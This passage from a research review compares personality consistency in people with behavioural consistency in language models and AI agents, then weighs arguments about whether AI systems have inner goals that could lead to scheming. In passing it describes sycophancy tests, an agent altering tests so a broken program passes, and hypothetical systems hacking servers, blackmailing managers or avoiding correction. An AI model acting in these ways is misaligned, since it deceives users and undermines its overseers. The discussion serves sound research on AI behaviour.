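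Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010), in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, asked 202 students at the University of California, Riverside, to write down what they had been doing at a set time the day before. The students did this on four occasions over several weeks. One was making dinner with her boyfriend in mind, and another had just finished a midterm. Each student then sorted 81 statements about the situation, such as "Context is potentially anxiety-inducing", into nine piles from least to most characteristic. The number of statements in each pile was fixed, so nobody could rate every statement as characteristic. The students sorted 67 statements about their own behaviour in the same way.

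The researchers correlated each student's four sortings with one another. This measures a different kind of consistency from the one Mischel and Epstein argued about, because it compares a person's behaviours with one another rather than with other people's. A student is consistent in this sense if what she does most in one situation is also what she does most in another. Some of that consistency is trivial, since hardly anyone sabotages others and nearly everyone usually seems relaxed. For this reason, two sortings picked at random from the whole study correlated at .23. Two by the same student correlated at .41 on average, so people had a recognisable style beyond what they shared with everyone else.

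Locke (2017), in *Cross Situational Self Consistency*, made a similar separation in several countries by removing the consistency that comes from shared norms about how people should behave. Before this correction, people in Japan were less consistent than others, and their weaker agreement with these norms fully explained the difference. After it, Locke still found a personal kind of consistency in every country.

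Students whose four situations were more alike also behaved more consistently, with a correlation of .66. Within individuals, about 87 per cent of students behaved more similarly in situations that were more alike. Situations reported by the same student were also more alike than situations reported by different students (.33 compared with .20), probably in part because people choose where they spend their time. A quiet student who avoids parties, for example, is seldom in situations that call for sociable behaviour.

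The .66 is probably too high, however. Each student described both the situation and the behaviour, one straight after the other, so a student who remembered an evening as tense would probably describe herself as tense too. Sherman and colleagues had other people rate the situations from the students' short written notes, and similarity by their ratings correlated with consistency at only .33. That figure avoids the problem but is probably too low, because a note such as "I was in class" leaves out almost everything about the class.

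When the researchers used both measures of similarity together, the outside raters' measure added almost nothing. Sherman and colleagues suggest that the situation as the person sees it is what matters, as Mischel would predict. But the result would look much the same if the students' two descriptions shared biases, and the study can't separate these explanations.

An earlier laboratory study by Michael Furr and Funder, published in 2004, gives some reason to favour the first. Students sat on a couch with a stranger of the opposite sex for five minutes, on two occasions, while observers recorded their behaviour. The two situations were objectively the same, but students who saw them as more different behaved less consistently. In a second experiment, students behaved more consistently when two situations shared the same partner or the same task. The students' own reports of their behaviour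 can't explain this result. Similar situations therefore tend to produce similar behaviour, though how strongly depends on who judges the similarity.

In 2014 John Rauthmann, with Sherman, Funder and others, reduced a set of statements describing situations to eight dimensions, among them duty, adversity and sociability. Researchers can use such dimensions to describe a new situation in a few numbers before anybody has acted in it. It is not yet clear whether a person's if-then profile over such dimensions predicts their behaviour in unfamiliar situations much better than the average of their past behaviour does.

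### Are some people more consistent than others?

Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested in 1974 that psychologists had found low consistency because they pooled everyone together. Friendliness might be a real trait in some people and irrelevant to others, whose erratic behaviour lowers the overall correlation. Bem and Allen asked students how much their friendliness varied from one situation to another. Among students who said it varied little, different measures of friendliness correlated at .57 on average, compared with .27 among the rest. If this result had held up, researchers could have attributed broad traits only to the people who have them.

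Bem and Allen's finding didn't hold up well. William Chaplin and Lewis Goldberg repeated the study with more traits in 1984 and didn't get the same result. The Carleton students' opinions of their own consistency also didn't match their consistency across situations, and Mischel and Peake found the same in Bem and Allen's own data. Bem and Allen's original correlations included ratings by parents and friends, who may have agreed with the student about her character without having seen her in very different situations.

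Other psychologists tried using other characteristics to identify consistent people in advance. Krahe lists several, such as how closely people monitor the impression they make and how much they attend to their own thoughts. Sherman concludes that studies of particular behaviours haven't found characteristics that reliably distinguish consistent people from inconsistent ones.

Some people are more consistent than others. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, whose 42 participants reported their feelings on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, found that people whose feelings were consistent between two situations were usually consistent between others too. *Personality Consistency and Situational Influences on Behavior*, which surveyed people repeatedly about their behaviour at work, found that those with more consistent personalities were also more consistent in helping colleagues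 and doing other work beyond their duties, partly because they saw their situations as more alike. W. W. Norton's *People Are Inconsistent*, a passage from Funder's textbook, adds that consistent people tend to be more mature and less neurotic. But the relation is weak. In the Riverside study, neuroticism correlated with consistency at −.20 after allowing for the similarity of the situations, so it identifies consistent people no better than questionnaires predict single acts.

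Mischel and Shoda later reanalysed the data on the Carleton students using if-then profiles. Among students who considered themselves consistently conscientious, the average stability of the profile was close to .5, while among the others it was negligible. A student who always takes thorough notes and always leaves her room in a mess may therefore be right to call herself consistent, even though her behaviour lowers the correlation between situations. The reanalysis used old data on a single trait, so somebody should repeat it before relying on it. If the result is correct, people's reports of their own consistency are useful for judging how reliably their pattern of behaviour recurs, but not for predicting how they will behave in a new situation.

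## Do language models behave consistently across situations?

A language model is a neural network that generates text in response to a prompt, the text someone gives it. Companies usually train it further to follow instructions, which gives it a default persona, the character it presents when nobody asks for a different one. Language models are convenient to study. A model doesn't remember earlier sessions unless someone adds them to the prompt, so researchers can ask it the same question in hundreds of slightly different situations. They can also compare dozens of models, much as Newcomb compared the boys at his camp. Even so, much of the research relies on questionnaires, as personality psychology did before 1968.

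### Questionnaires

In 2025 Serapio-García and colleagues reported, in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, that personality questionnaires can give reliable and valid measurements of language models. Psychologists usually call a questionnaire reliable if respondents who score high on one question tend to score high on the rest. But scores can also agree in this way for reasons unrelated to a trait.

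In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) investigated one such reason, a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the question. They gave 29 psychological instruments to 56 models, putting each question in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with those of large samples of people. Five instruments were the Big Five scales of a 300-item questionnaire, and the other 24 were questionnaires and choice tasks about taking risks.

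The Big Five scales contain two types of item. "I worry about things" is a forward item for neuroticism, because agreeing with it raises the score. "I keep my cool" is a reverse item, because agreeing with it lowers the score. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who just likes high numbers will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

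x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse one. The response bias b pushes every answer up or down by the same amount, and ε is noise. Over many items the noise mostly averages out, so a respondent's mean answer is θ + b on the forward items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse ones. Here are two made-up models on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3:

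| Model | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) | Mean on forward items | Mean on reverse items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

On a questionnaire with only forward items, both models would score 4 for neuroticism. The reverse items show that B's neuroticism is no higher than the midpoint.

The same idea can be applied to a whole group by correlating respondents' forward and reverse means. The correlation will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means will have low reverse means. It will be positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves both means in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent and there are enough items for the noise to be negligible, each mean has a variance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance, and their covariance is the bias variance minus the trait variance. The correlation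 ρ is this covariance divided by the variance of either mean, so bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents.

Among 20,993 people, the correlations for the five traits ranged from −.69 to −.82, so response bias made up 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Among the 56 models, the correlations ranged from +.61 to +.81, so bias made up 81 to 90 per cent of the differences. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations fall to between +.55 and +.74, and the share of bias to roughly 78 to 87 per cent.

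These percentages depend on which models take part, just as Bowers's shares for people and situations depended on which studies he collected. Forty-six of the 56 were open models, which anyone can download, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Half of those were small, with no more than about 7.5 billion. The other ten were commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and were less biased than the open ones. Their bias was about the same as the typical person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average of all the people in the sample, and every group of models does worse on that comparison. But this standard is too strict for a single model, because averaging thousands of people cancels out the biases of those who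 favour high numbers and those who favour low ones.

The reliability results are more damaging to the earlier claims. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, which would normally look like strong evidence of a trait. On instruments with equal numbers of forward and reverse items, the average correlation was close to zero. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse items correlated at −.95 with how well answers to the items agreed, compared with −.41 in people.

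The formula for averaging behaviour explains why the apparent reliability was so high. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a questionnaire's reliability, is the Spearman-Brown formula applied to items instead of acts. If ten items correlate at .61, alpha is (10 × .61) / (1 + 9 × .61), or .94. Averaging strengthens whatever the items have in common, whether that is a trait or a tendency to choose the number 4.

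Meyer and colleagues found that giving models choices to make avoided the problem no better than asking them questions about themselves. In some of the choice tasks, the respondent picks between a safe and a risky gamble, labelled A and B. When the labels are swapped, a respondent who likes risk will switch letters, while one who just prefers B will still pick B. They also found that response bias was larger for the risk instruments than for the personality ones.

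The bias was fairly stable. A model that chose high numbers in one questionnaire tended to choose them in similar ones, though less so when the type of instrument changed. By psychologists' definitions, this is a disposition, though a rather local one. A wish to please doesn't easily explain it, since some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement.

So the models may have stable characteristics that these questionnaires can't detect. Many of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a system without a body. Meyer and colleagues undermine much of the evidence for the published profiles, but they warn against concluding that language models have no dispositions at all.

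### Questionnaires against conduct

Mischel complained that questionnaires predicted behaviour weakly. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether questionnaire answers predicted behaviour in 12 language models. They used two questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on self-regulation, and tasks adapted from experiments on people. One task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, winning points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. Another measured sycophancy by having the model answer a moral dilemma, then showing it the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion to see whether it changed its answer to match. The remaining tasks measured social stereotyping and how well the model judged its own knowledge.

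About 24 per cent of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that research on people would predict, and chance would give 50 per cent. Counting every link, significant or not, the largest models did somewhat better, with 64 per cent in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B's figure was clearly better than chance. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results may not describe current systems.

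The comparison with people is also less direct than it looks. Psychologists who correlate a questionnaire with behaviour compare different people, but Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, comparing runs that differed only in the standing instructions, the amount of randomness and the random seed. This is like giving one student a questionnaire on 27 mornings and checking whether small changes in her answers predict what she does that afternoon. We wouldn't expect much of a link, even if her character strongly influenced both her answers and her behaviour. Han and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions made their Big Five answers about 40 per cent less variable, which leaves even less variation to predict from.

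Their last experiment avoids this problem because they changed the persona deliberately. When a prompt described the model as agreeable, its self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but its sycophancy increased under some wordings of the prompt and stayed the same under others. A persona with strong self-regulation raised the model's self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on how many cards it turned over. In these models, then, a prompt could easily change the self-description without changing the behaviour that should go with it in a person.

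A more recent study, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), does compare different models. Zhao and colleagues measured how models worked on real tasks and correlated the results with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. Extraversion, for example, correlated at only .07 with an energetic style of working. The p-values in the paper imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −.18 to .31. This pair alone therefore can't rule out a correlation as strong as the .30 that psychologists often find in people. But the largest correlation among the four matched pairs of traits and behaviours, .20 in size, was in the opposite direction to the one expected. This is about what we should expect if the questionnaires contain as little information about traits as Meyer and colleagues found. Low correlations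 between questionnaire scores and behaviour therefore don't show that models behave inconsistently, since the questionnaire may be at fault.

### Irrelevant stories and imaginary places

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same moral questions with and without a distraction. They took this idea directly from the person-situation debate, and cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful.

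The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures, with ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items in each set. A pleasant text might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They removed anything extreme enough to excuse someone from ordinary duties, such as a death in the family. The main test presented a story about "you", then the word "Later", then a moral choice between two actions. In 687 of the choices, one action was clearly better, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of ignoring him. In another 680, both actions broke some moral rule.

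Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed the moral rule. The largest change was in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. In the clear-cut cases, its average probability of choosing the moral action fell by more than 30 percentage points compared with no story. Much of this fall came from adding any story to the prompt, not from the story's mood. Every type of story lowered this model's score, including the pleasant ones, and compared with neutral stories, the largest average drop for any model was somewhat over 10 points. A model this small may handle the question less well when several hundred extra characters come before it.

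The effects on GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, were much smaller. Unpleasant stories made it significantly less likely to choose the moral action in the clear-cut cases, but had no significant effect on its judgements of 500 everyday actions, or of 250 real disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The study paired every story with every case, so these comparisons rested on thousands of answers, and a large effect would almost certainly have been visible. In the small Qwen3-4B, unpleasant stories raised the probability of calling an everyday action wrong by more than 15 percentage points compared with neutral ones. Pictures changed the choices of the two small models that received them by less than 2 points.

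We can't conclude from one large model that size is the reason. Shaw and colleagues compared different sizes within the same families and found that the larger model was sometimes the more sensitive one. GPT-4.1 may differ from the others in its training as well as its size. Several generations of models have also appeared since.

Sreenivasan and Kamtekar objected that subjects in the experiments on people might have seen the situation differently from the experimenter, and the same objection applies here. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning before answering, it sometimes treated the story as evidence about what the person in the scenario would probably do. After a story about an untidy roommate, it reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood. That is a sensible way to predict behaviour but a poor way to decide what is right, so in some cases the model may have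 been answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. Reasoning reduced the effect of the stories in the clear-cut cases but didn't remove it. Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to those circumstances.

This experiment tests the same model with and without the story, so it bears more directly than the seminary study on Doris's question of whether a moral disposition holds up in unfavourable conditions. The evidence that it doesn't is strong for Llama-3.2-3B and weak for GPT-4.1. The experiment doesn't measure whether models keep their rank order, and four models would be too few for that anyway.

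In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also changed the context, but measured the effect with a Big Five questionnaire. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, in six imaginary places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six imaginary life events, such as a divorce or the loss of a job. The models' scores hardly changed over five repetitions without any such context, but shifted when it was added, most of all for divorce and unemployment. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for openness and extraversion were up to 10 points higher in some places, on a scale with a maximum of 60.

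That fits a familiar pattern, in which behaviour is stable when the situation recurs and changes when the situation does. But the prompt told the models to take the circumstances into account, so a model that described itself the same way in a bar and after a divorce would have been ignoring its instructions. Yu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers, which guards against a preference for the first option but not against a general tendency to agree. The shifts show how models fill in a questionnaire for an imagined character, and finding out whether the models also act differently would take a separate test.

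Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on its own and inside two software frameworks, CAMEL and AutoGen, which add standing instructions and a way of organising the work around a language model. On its own, the model typically scored about 2 points lower in conscientiousness when the prompt placed it in a particular location. The drop was about 4 to 6 points in CAMEL and nearly 20 in AutoGen. The network was the same in all three cases, so its weights alone can't explain the difference. Anyone who attributes a trait to "the AI" should therefore specify whether they mean the network or the whole system built around it.

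### Are personas people or situations?

Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, replaced the questionnaire with situational judgement tests, which employers use to select staff. Each item describes a predicament and offers several reasonable responses. Psychologists wrote 20 scenarios from police work with six responses each, each expressing one of the traits in the HEXACO model, which is similar to the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. The researchers then used a language model to produce many variations of the scenarios.

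The researchers also used demographic data and police memoirs to create detailed police officer personas for the model to play, including types such as the Problem Solver and the Enforcer. Across 4 million answers, each persona's pattern of choices was stable when the researchers repeated the test. The personas' scores also correlated with how well the model, while playing them, did on separate tests of truthfulness and emotional understanding. Most of the main results came from a small model, Gemma-3-4B.

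Personas seem to have influenced behaviour more here than in Han and colleagues' study, but the two studies tested them very differently. Han and colleagues described a character in a few trait words and measured something only loosely related, such as turning over cards. Yost and colleagues supplied a life history and wrote the possible responses to express particular traits. A persona probably has more influence when one of the options obviously suits it. The choices were also only answers on a test, so we don't know whether a model given the Enforcer persona would act in character if it had real tools to use.

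The officers in the study were all personas running on the same network, and the differences between them came from the prompt. The results are evidence of fairly consistent characters if we think of each officer as a person. But if we think of the network as the person, the prompt is part of its situation, and the same results show that changing the situation changes its behaviour. Personality psychologists seldom have this problem, because a student at Carleton is still the same person when she is given different instructions. The second reading is usually the relevant one for claims about a trained network's goals.

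### What agents do at work

The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from records of AI agents, which are language models that work in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Zhao and colleagues gathered 345,667 such records from public tests and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 types of task. The agents were mostly trying to fix software, look things up or complete some other job, rather than describing themselves or imagining a situation.

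The researchers computed 318 features for each record. For 211 of them, they had another language model label what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing a command, and then calculated measures such as how often planning followed reasoning. The other 107 came from a program that counts types of words, such as pronouns and expressions of certainty. They then adjusted the scores for the type of task and for the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Without this adjustment, a model might seem talkative only because its harness prompted it for explanations.

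Each feature then had to pass three tests:

| Test | What it measures | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Agreement between two halves of the records for the same model and task | .70 | 179 |
| Cross-task consistency | Average correlation between models' scores on different types of task | .30 | 118 |
| Discriminability | Share of the adjusted variation that lies between models | .10 | 79 |

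The second test adapts Epstein's, replacing students with models and situations with types of task. The researchers set the minimum correlation at .30 because Mischel had found that correlations in human personality research rarely exceeded that.

The 79 remaining features have correlations across tasks ranging from .30 to .73, with a median of .49, compared with an average of .13 for the conscientious behaviours at Carleton. The comparison isn't fair, because the cut-off removed every feature below .30 and so guaranteed an average of at least .30 among the rest. The Carleton students would have looked consistent too if Mischel and Peake had dropped every pair of behaviours that correlated below .30.

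The number of features that passed the .30 cut-off is more informative, because the cut-off doesn't determine it. Of the 179 features that were stable within a task, 118 (about two thirds) reached .30 across tasks. Language models therefore seem to differ from one another in ways that carry over across kinds of task, at least in how they work and write.

Two things make this less striking. Many of the 118 features overlap, so they aren't all separate discoveries. For example, the shares of planning in the early, middle and late parts of a record count as three features. The tasks may also be more alike than their labels suggest. Just over half the records in the sample come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a family of tests in which agents work at a command line, and Zhao and colleagues divide its tasks into types such as science, security and software engineering. An agent that announces its plans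 while fixing a program at a command line will probably do the same while analysing data there. Comparing those tasks is more like comparing a person's behaviour on two arithmetic tests than comparing their behaviour on a test with their behaviour near an unguarded till.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether their results depended on any one type of task by leaving out each of the 12 in turn and repeating the analysis. The overlap with the original set of features averaged 87 per cent for features based on actions and 94 per cent for those based on words. This is reassuring, although any two of these analyses share most of their data.

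The third test also shows that, as with people, a model's usual way of working is much easier to predict than how it will do a single piece of work. The share of variation that lies between models equals the correlation between two randomly chosen records by the same model, and its median across the 79 features is .20. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages over 30 records would then correlate at about .88 with averages over another 30 from a similar mixture of tasks, but even a perfectly measured average would correlate at only about .45 with one new record.

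Using factor analysis, the researchers reduced the 79 features to six factors. Their names need some care:

- *Planful* agents state what they will do next at almost every step.
- *Deliberate* agents analyse what they have just seen before they act.
- *Talkative* agents write full sentences instead of terse notes, regardless of length.
- *Responsible* agents write as if they were working with the reader, using words like "we" and "please".
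- *Energetic* agents narrate what they are doing, with phrases such as "let me check" and "Great".
- *Absolutist* agents use many words like "never" and "all".

"Responsible" is a particularly misleading label, since an agent could say "please" and "thanks" while deleting the wrong files. "Absolutist" is the least stable of the six and changed considerably when the researchers left out software engineering. Planfulness depends on how much planning appears in the record, so a model that plans in reasoning its developer doesn't publish would score low however carefully it planned.

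The labels for actions are also fairly unreliable. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the labelling model was only .30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and for planning it was .22. Random labelling errors would average out over thousands of steps and mostly hide real differences between models. Systematic errors are more worrying because they could make planfulness partly another measure of writing style, for example if the labelling model counts every "I will now" as planning.

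Each profile describes a particular version of a model, and the company's next release may behave quite differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well above average on the energetic factor and close to average on planfulness. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored below average on the energetic factor and had the highest planfulness score of all 80 models. Across the sample, newer models tended to be more planful and less "responsible". The study's newest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, were recent when it appeared in September 2026, so it is much less dated than the other studies.

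All six factors concern how an agent works or writes. Language models may be more consistent in such expressive behaviour than in behaviour aimed at a goal, as Funder says people are, but Zhao and colleagues' features aren't designed to test this. An agent could score equally high on planfulness whether it is planning to repair a program or to alter the tests so that the broken program passes.

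## Is a trait, or a goal, a cause of behaviour or a summary of it?

A house may stay close to 18 degrees all year because it has a thermostat, or because its builders cut it into a hillside, where the temperature of the rock barely changes. The hillside house has no temperature setting. Its depth, thick walls and small windows keep it steady, so regular behaviour doesn't need a single inner source. A single inner source can also produce irregular behaviour, as when a thermostat left at the same setting runs the boiler all day in January and hardly at all in May.

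The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar point about intelligence tests in 1916. Charles Spearman had explained the positive correlations between tests by a general ability, and Thomson showed that many small, unrelated abilities could also produce them. His argument applies to cheating too. Suppose that 100 unrelated habits and beliefs affect whether children cheat, and that each kind of cheating depends equally on 23 of them, picked at random. Any two kinds then share an average of 23 × 23/100, or about 5.3, of these influences, so the average correlation between them is 5.3/23, or .23. This matches Hartshorne and May's figure, but a general tendency to be dishonest could also produce it, so nobody can tell from the average correlation which explanation is right.

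### What kind of thing is a trait?

Gordon Allport thought that traits really exist inside people. In his 1937 book *Personality*, he described a trait as a structure in the nervous system that makes different situations functionally equivalent, meaning that they all set off the same general tendency. The responses may look nothing alike. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), a study of language models that takes up Allport's idea, gives the example of agreeableness, which may lead to reassurance in one situation and compromise in another. On this view, a dishonest boy copies in tests and takes coins because he sees both as chances to get something for nothing. Someone who knew this could predict that he will also lie about his age to get a cheaper train ticket.

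Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, took nearly the opposite view. They held that a disposition summarises how often someone acts in certain ways and explains nothing by itself. In *The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions* (1981), they had people name acts that show aloofness, gregariousness or submissiveness, collected 100 acts for each, and established which were most typical. They then assessed a person by how often they performed the typical acts over a period of observation.

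By this standard, Mary is dominant at work if she does more dominant things over three months than most of her colleagues. Knowing this may help us predict the next three months, just as rainfall records help us predict how wet next April will be. But saying she interrupted a meeting because she is dominant would be like saying it rained this morning because it often rains here.

Counting acts also requires deciding which trait each act belongs to. Angleitner and Demtröder (1988), in *Acts and dispositions*, repeated the research in Germany with 100 translated acts for each of six traits, and found that many acts were highly typical of more than one trait. An interruption, for example, might count as either dominant or quarrelsome. To decide, we would probably ask what Mary was trying to do, which is again a question about causes, and the summary left those out.

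A count of past acts also misses dispositions that have had no chance to appear. A vase that nobody has ever dropped is still fragile, and a boy who has never been alone with money may still be inclined to steal it. In 1987 Jack Wright and Mischel addressed this problem by defining a disposition as a cluster of if-then statements that link kinds of situation to kinds of behaviour. They measured how often children acted aggressively in each kind of situation rather than overall. Children whom observers judged aggressive did not behave aggressively everywhere. They differed from the others most predictably in situations that required social skills or self-control the observers thought they lacked.

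An if-then statement describes what someone would do but doesn't explain why. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that there is nothing further to know about a disposition as such, because calling glass brittle just means it would shatter if something struck it. D. M. Armstrong disagreed. He thought brittle glass must differ physically from glass that isn't brittle, and he identified the brittleness with the molecular structure that makes it shatter. Mischel had moved towards Armstrong's view by 1995, when he and Shoda proposed a stable network of thoughts and feelings to explain children's profiles.

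Ryle and Armstrong would make the same predictions about a glass that somebody is about to drop. They would differ in how they could predict the behaviour of a new kind of glass that nobody has ever struck. Armstrong could examine its molecules, while Ryle would have to wait until something struck it or rely on how similar glass had behaved.

### Differences between people and causes within them

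Psychologists discovered the Big Five traits by comparing people, but some treat the traits as causes that operate inside each person. In Robert McCrae and Paul Costa's Five-Factor Theory, the traits are biologically based tendencies that influence a person's habits, attitudes and behaviour. One difficulty, Shchebetenko points out, is that these tendencies are supposed to underlie people's descriptions of themselves, but psychologists usually study the tendencies by collecting such descriptions.

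In 2003, Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected more generally that a factor found by comparing people needn't exist in any one of them. Suppose three typists average 30, 50 and 70 words a minute and make 8, 5 and 2 errors a page, respectively. The faster typists make fewer errors, but each typist makes more errors when hurrying. A psychologist could correctly describe the differences between them with a single factor of typing skill, but would be wrong to expect the slowest typist to make fewer errors on days when she types fast.

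Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf tested this for the Big Five in 1998 by having 22 students describe themselves every day for 90 days. The five factors described the day-to-day changes of the average student fairly well but fitted many individual students poorly. This is only moderately strong evidence for Borsboom's objection, because the sample was small and the data were self-descriptions.

Borsboom and Angélique Cramer later suggested another way a factor could appear without a common cause. Someone who likes people goes to more parties, gets better at talking to strangers there, and then likes parties more. Liking people, going to parties and talking easily would be correlated because each affects the others, even though no separate extraversion causes all three.

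Defenders of Five-Factor Theory can reply that the differences between people must have causes, and twin studies attribute roughly 40 per cent of the differences in Big Five scores to genes. This is good evidence that something in people contributes to their scores, but not that each trait has a single cause, because genes could act on hundreds of separate habits and reactions, like the 100 influences on cheating.

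Shchebetenko takes a middle position. He treats a disposition as a recurrent pattern in what someone does, which we can use to predict behaviour without assuming that the pattern causes it. Psychologists then have to explain the pattern. This seems right, and it allows the explanation to differ from person to person. One person may be punctual because she hates wasting other people's time, and another because his bus always arrives early.

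### The arguments against inner goals

The goal reductionism of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* resembles Buss and Craik's view of traits, although this comparison is an inference and is not in the essay. Belrose and Pope give several reasons to doubt that training would produce a separate goal slot like the one Carlsmith described.

One reason, which Belrose and Pope quote from Beren Millidge, is that a system able to pursue any goal has to learn and keep information that is irrelevant to its present one, and can't use the shortcuts that a fixed goal allows. A program that only ever has to reach the coin can learn a few habits that work in its mazes. If someone might later tell it to find the exit or avoid the walls, it needs to know much more about mazes. Belrose and Pope add that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network on a task than by assembling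 it from separately trained modules.

In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they have distinct parts such as hearts and lungs. The objection is fair, because training a network as a whole doesn't mean that its parts will stay mixed together. The argument that flexibility is too demanding is also weaker for language models than for the program in the maze. A model that follows instructions already has to pursue thousands of goals that users describe in prompts, so it already has much of what flexibility requires. But people worry about lasting goals, and these goals disappear with the prompt.

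Belrose and Pope also argue that even a system with an explicit inner objective may not pursue that objective in any general sense. They imagine a program that plans operations for a hospital. It works in three steps:

1. A language model proposes a number of plans, N.
2. A classifier, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit.
3. The program picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

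The program has an inner objective, to minimise the classifier's estimate, but its choices also depend on which plans the language model tends to generate. If the model generates a plan to bribe a judge once in a billion plans, a program that considers 1,000 plans has about a one-in-a-million chance of encountering that option. If the program considers an enormous number of plans, it will probably find some that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre forever without operating on anybody. Belrose and Pope think it would not hack the hospital's server or blackmail its managers, because such plans are not the best match for the simple features that distinguished safe plans from risky ones in past cases.

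This example shows that an inner objective doesn't always produce coherent pursuit of that objective. It works largely because the classifier judges the plan itself. Another reader sketched a system that also proposes many actions and picks the one with the best score, but its scores depend on predicted consequences. If that system could predict that hacking the server would lower its future scores for risk, it might well choose to do so. The reader had to assume a very accurate model of the world, a fixed goal slot and a search over as many as 2⁶⁴ actions, so this sketch isn't a forecast about real networks either. Together, the examples suggest that the effect of an inner objective depends on what the rest of the system can propose and predict.

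A third argument starts from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the black dots are flies, both aims produce the same snaps, so natural selection can't favour either. Fodor considered this a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following Alex Rosenberg, think Fodor's mistake was to assume that the frog has one precise aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that snap usefully in the ponds where they live, just as training only has to produce AI systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

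That answer is satisfactory for the frog. But if a child throws black pellets into the pond, we can see whether the frog snaps at them, and this matters a great deal if the pond is going to fill up with pellets. Belrose and Pope can accept this, since it is a question about behaviour, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which of a system's learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Someone who suspects scheming wants to know the same thing, so dropping the word "goal" changes the description of the problem without solving it.

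### Can we reduce goals to behaviour?

The reader who brought up evolution also pointed out that reductionists could identify a goal with a mechanism inside the system, as Armstrong did with brittleness, instead of reducing it to behaviour. Belrose and Pope anticipated this reply. They argue that a system's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in at least one possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more fundamental, though they admit the argument isn't conclusive.

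A goal could cause behaviour even if changing the goal always changed what the system would do in some possible situation. Changing a thermostat's setting always changes what the boiler would do in some possible weather, yet the setting causes the boiler to run, and not the other way round. Belrose and Pope's standard also covers every possible situation, including ones that will never occur, so two systems could behave identically in every test anyone has run and still have different goals by that standard.

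The same reader complained that the essay came close to behaviourism, the view that psychology should study only behaviour and the conditions that produce it, and that psychologists had good reasons to abandon it. A defender of the essay replied that behaviourism suits AI much better than it suits people, because common training methods directly make some actions more probable and others less so. This is true of the actions that occur in training, but the methods work by changing numbers throughout the network. Those changes also affect what the network does in other situations, so we can't infer its behaviour in a new maze from the list of rewarded actions alone.

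This reader also thought the essay's conclusion about goals was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, and that its arguments gave little direct evidence about either. Another reader agreed that the first very useful AI systems may lack hidden inner goals of the traditional kind, but pointed out that at least some people seem to have inner goals, and that people scheme even when an employer has selected them for good behaviour. Anyone arguing that AI systems won't scheme has to identify a relevant difference between them and us.

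Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, far below Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent. Their case against goal slots can't support such a low figure on its own, because a system with no slot but with learned habits of gaining influence and avoiding correction might behave much like a schemer. Their arguments against counting possible goals bear more directly on the probability.

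### A goal square and a useless key

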